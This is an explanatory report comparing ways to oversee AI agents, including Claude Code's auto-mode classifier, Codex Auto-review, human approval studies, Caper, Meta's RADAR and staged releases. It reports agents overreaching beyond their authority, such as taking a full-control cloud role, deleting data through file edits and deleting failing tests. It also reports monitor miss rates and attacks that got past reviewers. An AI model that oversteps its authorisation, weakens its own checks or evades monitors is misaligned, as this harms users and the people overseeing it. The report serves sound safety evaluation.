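Blocking an action can also leave a customer worse off. Suppose the rental agent cancels a customer's old booking and then the guard refuses the new one because her licence has expired. The guard was right to allow the cancellation and right to refuse the new booking, but she now has no car. A guard that checks one call at a time can't prevent this unless someone has written a rule about the order of the two steps. Yu and colleagues found a milder case in the shop, which allows only one change per order. An agent that changes the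 items first can no longer correct the delivery address, with or without a guard. *PolicyGuide* (2026) proposes guiding the agent through the whole workflow instead of checking each action alone, which could catch such problems before the first step.

#### Handing over to a person

In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer asked for a full refund and insisted that he had booked ten hours earlier. The database showed an older booking that was not eligible for one. The checker blocked the refund, and the agent explained the rule and transferred him to a staff member. The benchmark counted this as a success because the airline's policy required a refusal.

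Handing the task to a person is most useful when the agent has no permitted way to finish it. The script abandoned 60 evacuation episodes. No compliant facility was reachable in any of them, so better messages and more attempts would not have helped. A person with enough authority could have approved an exception or found another facility. The simulation counted those records as undelivered, but in a real evacuation the casualty would still need treatment.

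## Should a person, a model or a fixed rule decide?

A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same action, but it often can't distinguish actions the user intended from ones they didn't. The user knows what they intended, but may approve requests without reading them. A second model can compare every action with what the user asked for, however many actions there are, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a rule's.

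Claude Code's auto mode combines decisions by a person, a model and fixed rules. Version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the following order of checks:

1. Fixed rules come first. Tools that only read or search run at once, and so do commands that the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends permissions that are broad enough to let any code run, such as one for every Python command.
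2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control.
3. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a separate model. A fast filter answers only yes or no to blocking, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and that slower check decides.

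Users and administrators can also write rules that always block an action or always ask a person. Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier, according to Anthropic's documentation.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After repeated blocks, the decision returns to the user.

The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. The classifier must also judge what the user has authorised, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a batch deletion. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode caught the agent choosing a role with full control of the cloud account. A fixed rule against that role would also have caught this, but it would have blocked users who wanted that role too.

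The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approval, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed less but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

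This design leaves the classifier without some of the facts it needs. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up. Anthropic has since supplied a few facts directly. For example, the classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

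### How Codex Auto-review differs

Codex's Auto-review checks fewer actions than Claude Code's classifier, because its reviewer receives only requests to go beyond the sandbox. If an agent runs a script that deletes the project's source code, Claude Code's classifier might stop it, but Codex's reviewer never receives the command. However, the sandbox keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer without relying on a model's judgement.

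*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the user faced three questions instead of the 720 they would have faced without Auto-review. The reviewer denied seven requests. The agent found a safer alternative for four of them and asked the user about the other three. If the reviewer keeps refusing, Codex ends the agent's turn.

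Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The score measures agreement with those users, so refusing a dangerous request that a tired user had approved would lower it. In a separate test on synthetic examples of overreach, auto-review denied 90.3% and missed 9.7%. Anthropic reported a higher miss rate for auto mode on real overreach, but synthetic cases may be easier, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better.

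### Approval fatigue

Both companies built these reviewers because people stop paying attention to prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

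Users' efforts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules cover every Python or Node command, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI who allowed any command beginning with "python". Without a model to review them, these users' commands would often run unreviewed.

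### A test with 1,053 people

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a workspace built for the study and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

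The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic's figures for where they disagreed give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands here, or 89.6%. This is barely more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

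The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

Two features of the study could exaggerate the gap. The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake, and an engineer who could lose a real database might read more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a model with a list of dangerous things to block. The deletion at PocketOS would have been reasonable if the disk had held only test data, so recognising the danger required knowing what that disk held.

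On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that scored higher. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for routine prompts. The study is a much weaker guide to how well an engineer reviews one important change to a system she is responsible for.

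### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

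Unlike the tester study, this comparison comes from real work, but users chose their own mode. People may approve actions manually because they work on riskier systems, in which case their sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

Anthropic's rates of serious harm are percentages of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were almost equally safe. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the safety systems flagged 4,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto-mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, 252 manual sessions and 240 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. The difference in rates would come from the safety systems flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders can't rule this out.

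The grading also adds some uncertainty, because a model may misjudge what a user wanted. The result is modest evidence that auto mode does no worse than ordinary manual approval, but it doesn't establish that switching modes would cut a company's serious accidents by more than half.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published two error rates for the whole auto mode system. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

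With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. People had already caught many of these cases, so the sample can't show whether people or the classifier would catch more.

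In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's history. The request sounds like permission, but the user never mentioned the history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

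Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous. The classifier would catch about eight of them, but it would also block about 40 (0.4%) of the 9,990 harmless calls. Only about one in six of its 48 blocks would be correct.

In the same example, the fast filter alone, with a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-block rate of 8.5%, would catch about nine dangerous calls and block about 849 harmless ones. Anthropic added the slower check because it avoids about 800 of those needless blocks, though it lets through roughly one more dangerous call. That tradeoff makes sense if a missed call means an afternoon's repairs, but not if it means losing the only copy of a customer database.

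So many blocks are false that the number of blocks is a poor measure of the harm prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in simulated operations work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent in auto mode. The requests were to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, delete old files from cloud storage, delete code branches, or restart services. The wording ranged from an exact command to a hint such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

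Each request had a fixed list of what the agent could change and what it had to leave alone. For the job above, it could cancel job-dev-4812-a but had to leave job-dev-4812-s running. A second model then judged every action that changed something. A person rechecked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

The agents attempted 253 such actions. "Dangerous" here means that the action affected something the user had not authorised:

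| | Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, unchecked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The overall miss rate of 81.0% includes file edits that the classifier could not block. Most occurred in the cloud-storage task. When an agent couldn't find the usual storage command, it edited a project file where the simulation listed its stored objects, and this counted as deleting the objects.

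At most companies, editing a project file wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. Ji and colleagues point out that some projects do keep live systems' settings in such files. Often, though, an edited setting takes effect only after someone runs a separate command, which the classifier would check. The gap exists, but this simulation probably makes it look more common than it is.

The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The storage task accounted for 84 of the 142 dangerous actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those 84. Without that task, the miss rate would have been 37 out of 58, or 64%.

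That still leaves a large difference from Anthropic's 17%, and the choice of scenarios probably explains much of it. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling them apart often requires knowing who owns a job or which environment a service belongs to, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that contain those facts. The researchers stress that the two figures don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different workloads.

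A company's own miss rate depends on how often its staff make vague requests like these. If a tenth of the dangerous actions came from them and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, the classifier would miss about 22% of the dangerous actions. If half came from them, it would miss about 44%. Vague requests do occur in practice, and Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

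Agents completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks, a difference that could be chance. Almost all of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier blocked some unauthorised restarts in production but also many legitimate ones. Across all tasks, its false-block rate was 34.8% for requests that involved production or other shared systems and 9.2% for the rest.

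### When the command hides the damage

Reading a command, even an unambiguous one, may not be enough to tell what it will do. `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but the project's build file determines what it deletes, and a faulty build file could make it delete the source code. A person reading the prompt would have the same difficulty as a classifier unless she opened the build file.

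*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested letting the reviewer inspect a command's effects before deciding. Its system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access and lists the important changes. A model then compares those changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

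They compared Caper with other approvers on two sets of tasks. One has 682 development tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm. The other has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| Approver | Harm in development tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
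|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three general guard models | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The rule-based checker and auto mode did about equally well in the development tasks, so the choice between a rule and a model mattered less than what the approver could inspect. A stricter approver didn't solve the problem either, because Caper's own model, without the list of effects, reduced harm in the hidden-damage tasks to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

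Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a different company's model as the agent, so it might do better with its usual classifier. They also built the second set of tasks themselves, and those tasks suit Caper well. The twins are still a fair test of the basic point, because an approver with identical information about two commands has no basis for blocking only one.

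A trial run can't cover every action. Caper can undo changes to local files but not a sent email or a deletion on another company's servers, so it cuts off the network. In the PocketOS case, it could have reported an attempted connection to Railway but not what the disk contained, because a guard would have to query Railway to find that out.

### Deliberate attacks

All of these reviewers also face people who try to make an agent misbehave. Anthropic reports that after a round of testing with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks in three categories and 90.2% across all categories. They say most of the additional misses were not serious.

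Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode switched off, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, also repeated the same 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would be. If each scenario counts once, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. In August 2026 an outside researcher, Rehberger, reported attacks on auto mode that succeeded in three or four out of five runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Those runs show that the success rate is above zero, but five are too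 few to estimate it.

### Which decisions suit which decider

A fixed rule is the best choice when software can look up everything the decision depends on, as with the airline's cancellation policy, or when nobody should ever take the action. OpenAI (2026) describes such rules in its own use of Codex. Some let the agent run harmless commands, such as reading a server's logs, and reach approved websites. Others block certain sites, and unfamiliar sites need approval. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including the one that turns off most permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

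Rules and sandboxes also leave fewer decisions for people and models to make. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox's limits before teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

A model is more useful when commands are too varied for fixed rules to anticipate and too numerous for a person to review carefully. It can detect that an action doesn't fit the request, but it will miss some, so the damage from a miss should be recoverable. Suppose an agent tries to delete a production database once a year and the model misses 17% of such attempts. The firm would then lose a database about once every six years, which might be tolerable, but only with a tested backup.

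Anthropic recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, although people in its own study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers in that study answered prompt after prompt in a workspace they had no stake in, while the recommendation concerns occasional decisions about systems that matter to the reviewer. People plausibly do much better under those conditions, but the study didn't test this.

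A firm can make good review more likely by asking for approval rarely and showing the reviewer what the action would affect. The car-rental firm could use a fixed rule to require a person's approval for every production deletion and leave other shell commands to the classifier. The prompt should give the database's name, the number of bookings in it and the date of the last backup. A prompt that shows only "Allow this command?" and a disk's identification number gives the reviewer almost no basis for a decision.

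A later experiment supports asking a person about shared live systems in particular. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 operations requests of varying clarity, with no approval step. On systems that direct traffic or manage servers, agents exceeded the proper scope in 60% to 77% of runs, compared with at most 38% in other kinds of work. They were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect other people, acting in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the lower-risk ones.

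The same experiment shows how much a person can contribute before the agent starts. When the agent acted, it did so safely 67.9% of the time if the request named the exact target, but 8.6% of the time if the request gave the vaguest description. Asking the agent to delete the disk "staging-3" instead of to "clean up the old disks" also gives a classifier a name to compare with the agent's command.

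## How does a release pipeline stop a faulty change?

Before agent-written code reaches customers, most software companies put it through a release pipeline, a series of steps between a draft and the live system. Suppose the car-rental firm's agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into the firm's shared code, for its rewritten booking search. A typical pipeline can stop the change at any of these steps:

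| Step | What stops the change | Who can usually override it |
|---|---|---|
| Build: software turns the code into a program | An error leaves no working program | Nobody, because there is nothing to release |
| Automated tests: software tries out the program | A required test fails | Administrators of the shared code |
| Static checks: tools read the code without running it | A tool finds a problem, such as a password in the code | Administrators, or anyone who can record an exception |
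| Review: a person or a model reads the change | A reviewer objects, or too few approve | Administrators, or anyone who can dismiss an objection |
| Merge: the code joins the shared code | The server finds a required check or approval missing | Administrators |
| Staging: the new version runs on a test copy | It fails there | The person in charge of the release |
| Staged release: a few customers get the new version | It does worse than the old version | The person in charge of the release |
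| Automatic rollback: software watches the live system | Errors pass a set limit, and the old version returns | The engineer on duty |

The order varies. GitHub's *About protected branches*, for example, describes a setting that requires a successful deployment to staging before the merge.

Each step catches different faults. A call to a function that doesn't exist may break the build, and a test may catch a wrong price. If a change makes the search hide one-way rentals and no test looks for them, the fault will go unnoticed unless a reviewer spots it or it shows up when the first customers use the search.

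### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

An agent with a shell can usually edit every file in its working copy, including the tests and the settings that decide which tests run. It may weaken a check without meaning to evade it; for example, an agent told to fix a failing build might delete the failing test because it looks outdated. The required checks should therefore run on a server that the agent can't reconfigure, and that server should block the merge if they fail.

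GitHub, where many companies keep their code, offers this through protected branches. A branch is a line of development, and protecting the main one lets a company require approvals and successful checks before anything joins it. Several of the details determine whether the protection works:

- Administrators are exempt by default. An agent that uses an administrator's login gets the same exemption, much as Kiro reportedly had its engineer's permissions at AWS. The company can apply the rules to administrators too.
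- Anyone with write access can report the result of a check, unless the company accepts results only from one named app.
- A skipped check counts as a pass. If a condition in the settings causes a test job to skip the agent's change, the job won't block the merge, so this part of the gate fails open.
- If a reviewer has asked for changes and is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection. The company can restrict this to certain people.
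- An approval can remain valid after the author adds more code. The company can cancel old approvals automatically, or require someone other than the last contributor to approve the latest version.

A company can also require a named owner to approve changes to particular files. If the rental firm makes an engineer the owner of the test settings, the agent can propose deleting a test but can't merge the deletion without the engineer's approval.

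Two changes can each pass their tests and still fail together. One agent might rename the function that calculates prices while another adds a page that uses the old name. GitHub's merge queue prevents this by testing each change together with the latest shared code and the changes ahead of it in the queue. This check matters more as agents submit more changes at once.

None of these rules help if the agent has credentials to install code directly on the live system. The common mistakes listed in AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* include making changes manually and using emergency procedures that skip steps. It is safer to give deployment credentials only to the pipeline and to have a faster version of it ready for emergencies.

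### When reviewers can't keep up

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

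Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and approvals without comment stayed at about 50%.

The decline in human review may be unusually steep at this company, which had a public target and no limits on AI spending. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person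 with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

#### What reverts reveal

Despite the thinner review, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change by restoring the old code, fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about whether customers were harmed.

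A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. If the rental firm discovers the missing one-way rentals and adds them back with a new pull request, there is no revert. There is also none if nobody notices the fault, which thinner review could make more likely. A revert also doesn't show how much damage the change did. Reverting a change that misplaced a button counts the same as reverting one that caused a six-hour outage, and some reverts are only precautions.

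The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays the same. If 2% of changes need a revert and volume grows from 1,000 to 3,100 changes a month, monthly reverts rise from 20 to 62, and customers encounter about three times as many of these faults. In the study, developers' use of AI was associated with about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

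He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after an AI-authored pull request, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so these developers were probably busier overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the code in the earlier pull request, and they had no data on outages or other incidents.

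### Automated code review

An AI reviewer can read every change, but developers will ignore it if it raises too many false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI runs on all its own pull requests. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

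A reviewer's precision is the share of its comments that identify a real problem, and its recall is the share of real problems that it comments on. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision. Its account plots this tradeoff on a chart but doesn't state either measure as a number. The aim is to make comments for which this value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

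Suppose checking a comment takes $20 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm costs another $30 in lost trust. A comment about a $500 bug is then worth making if it has at least a 9% chance of being correct. That threshold rises to 91% for a $25 bug and falls to 0.1% for a $50,000 bug in payment code. A reviewer tuned for ordinary code will therefore leave out too many worthwhile comments on payment code. OpenAI lets teams adjust the reviewer with written instructions for particular parts of a project.

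Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. These figures show that developers find many of the comments useful, but they don't measure precision or recall. An author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change, and a bug the reviewer misses produces no comment.

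The agent and the reviewer are also the same model, so they may have the same blind spots. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computing time, the share of known bugs it found fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) examines what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. It recommends extra tests, static checks and a staged release for high-risk changes, and much less for documentation fixes.

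Having a different company's model review a fix doesn't guarantee a better result. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) had models from different providers review and revise fixes for 12 software problems. Of 40 completed runs, four passed a set of hidden tests, and all four had already passed before the review. The experiment found no benefit from this kind of review, but it was too small to show that there is none.

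A company can set GitHub to block a merge until someone resolves every comment, although the person who wrote the code may be able to resolve them without changing it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta goes further and lets software approve and merge some changes with no human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system, called RADAR. An AI-written change usually passes through three layers:

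1. Fixed rules exclude some code, such as open-source code and code under financial-reporting controls. Many AI-written changes come from a runbook, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of edit. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes.
2. A machine-learning model scores the chance that the change will cause an incident. Changes from trusted runbooks have to be among the safest 50%, and other AI-written changes among the safest 20%.
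3. A language model reads the code. It has to find every part of the change safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

If any layer rejects the change, a person reviews it. Approved changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. The default is stricter for changes that people write, and only the safest 5% of those can merge before a human review.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate of changes outside RADAR and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

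#### Why one-fiftieth is not the effect of RADAR

RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they should have a low incident rate whoever reviews them. In Adams and colleagues' example of the risk score, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would cause 60 of them, or one per 167 changes, and the other 90,000 would cause 40, or one per 2,250. The unflagged changes would have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones even if people reviewed both groups in the same way.

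*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect with an earlier version of the score. The half of changes at Meta that were scored riskiest contained 84.6% of those that caused severe faults, so the safer half caused severe faults at less than one-fifth the rate of the riskier half. RADAR adds further filters, so selection could explain all of the one-fiftieth figure. RADAR could even be worse than human review. If the same changes would have had one-hundredth the usual incident rate with human reviewers, RADAR would have doubled their incidents.

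The rate also looks lower because Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. If those changes were never merged at all, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, dividing by merged changes alone would make the figure about one thirty-first.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they don't compare changes with equal risk scores. Their closest substitute is a note that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on Meta's own judgement in hindsight.

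Meta could better test whether human review reduces incidents by also sending a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers. If one in 10,000 of these changes caused an incident, 331,720 changes would produce about 17 incidents in each half. With so few incidents, Meta could detect only a large difference between the halves.

Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and says safety did not suffer. But the paper supports this only with the same overall rates, not with separate rates for before and after Meta relaxed the limit. The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible as written. It probably means human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

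Any risk score will let some dangerous changes through. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a model at Amazon's Prime Video that could replace a complete ban on releases during live events. Of the changes the model flagged, 92.6% were risky. It caught 78.8% of all risky changes and would have let through the other 21.2%, which a ban would have stopped.

### Releasing to a few customers first

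In Google's experience, most incidents start with the release of new software or settings. A staged release sends a small share of traffic, called the canary, to the new version and the rest, called the control, to the old one. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives but handles only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The pipeline compares the two groups and can restore the old version or call an engineer if the canary does much worse.

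Rare faults need more traffic to show up. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects 0.1% of requests has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 requests, but only about a 10% chance in 100. Amazon's pipelines may wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 of a certain kind, according to an Amazon account quoted by Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools. They also typically wait at least an hour after the first small deployment and 12 hours after the first group of regions. For rare faults, the hours of waiting probably matter more than a minimum of 100 requests.

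Seeing an error once is usually not enough to justify a halt, because sound software also has failed requests, for example when a customer's connection drops. Suppose 0.1% of the rental firm's requests fail anyway, and the fault raises this to 0.2%. In 3,000 requests, the firm should expect about three errors from a sound version and six from the faulty one. If errors occur independently, different rules for halting would perform as follows:

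| Requests to the new version | Halt after | Sound releases halted | Faulty releases halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 error | 95% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 8 errors | 1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 45 errors | 1% | 98% |

The first rule would stop nearly every release, and the staff would soon turn it off. The second stops few sound releases but misses about three-quarters of the faulty ones. The third works well, but the fault causes about 30 requests to fail, instead of three, before the firm has enough data. If the firm handles 300,000 requests a day, collecting those 30,000 requests takes ten days with 1% of traffic or one day with 10%.

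*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google service that fails a release only if the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 for a score that combines several measurements.

Google's service also learns which differences are normal. This reduces false alarms, but if someone keeps retrying a release with a real fault, the service eventually treats the faulty behaviour as normal. An agent that retries failed releases automatically could cause this quickly, so a company should limit the agent's retries. When the service can't reach a verdict, it returns "none", and the company has to decide whether its release tool should stop or continue.

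Some faults produce no errors. The search that hides one-way rentals answers every request successfully, so the firm would have to notice a fall in bookings. Suppose 10% of visitors normally book a car, and one in 25 bookings is one-way. The fault would lower the booking rate by 0.4 percentage points, to 9.6%, but with 3,000 visitors, chance alone typically moves the rate by about half a percentage point. The firm would need far more visitors, or a separate count of one-way bookings, to detect the fault.

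There is little evidence on how many incidents staged releases prevent in practice. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley cite an estimate by the navigation company Waze that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. They don't explain how Waze arrived at the figure, and Davidovich works there.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Automatic rollback replaces the new code with the old. AWS also recommends feature flags, settings that let a team switch off one new feature without replacing the whole version. Both stop further harm from the code, but neither restores deleted bookings, recalls sent emails or returns payments.

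A staged release still helps with payments because it limits how many go wrong. Suppose the rental firm takes 10,000 payments a day, and a new version charges 20% of customers twice. In an hour, a full release would double-charge about 83 customers, while a release to 1% of traffic would double-charge about one.

A canary release gives less protection when both versions share a database. If the new version deletes old reservations as soon as it starts, every customer loses them, even if that version handles only 1% of traffic. Comparing the two versions may also miss the fault, because customers on both are affected. Google warns that a bad canary can harm the control group in this way. For a change like this, the firm should test the deletion on a copy of the database and make a backup before release.

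*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends planning compensating actions, such as refunds, for effects that a rollback can't reverse. For the double charges, the firm would need a record of which version handled each payment, so that its staff know whom to refund. The paper also recommends deciding in advance what condition will stop a release and giving someone explicit authority to stop it.

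## How much does a passing test prove?

A test gate stops only the faults its tests detect, and tests can run every line of a program and still detect few of them. A staged release then has to limit the damage from the faults the tests missed.

Suppose the car-rental firm gives 10% off any rental of seven days or more, and its website calculates prices like this:

```
function price(days, daily_rate):
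    total = days × daily_rate
    if days >= 7:
        total = total × 0.9
    return total
```

The firm has two tests, both using a rate of $50 a day. One checks that a three-day rental costs $150, and the other checks that a ten-day rental costs $450. Together they run every line, so their coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is 100%.

Mutation testing comes closer to measuring what the firm needs to know. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails. Here are four mutants of the price function:

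| Deliberate fault | Detected? |
|---|---|
| `days × daily_rate` becomes `days + daily_rate` | Yes, three days cost $53 instead of $150 |
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | Yes, ten days cost $400 instead of $450 |
| `>= 7` becomes `> 7` | No, although seven days now cost $350 instead of $315 |
| `>= 7` becomes `>= 6` | No, although six days now cost $270 instead of $300 |

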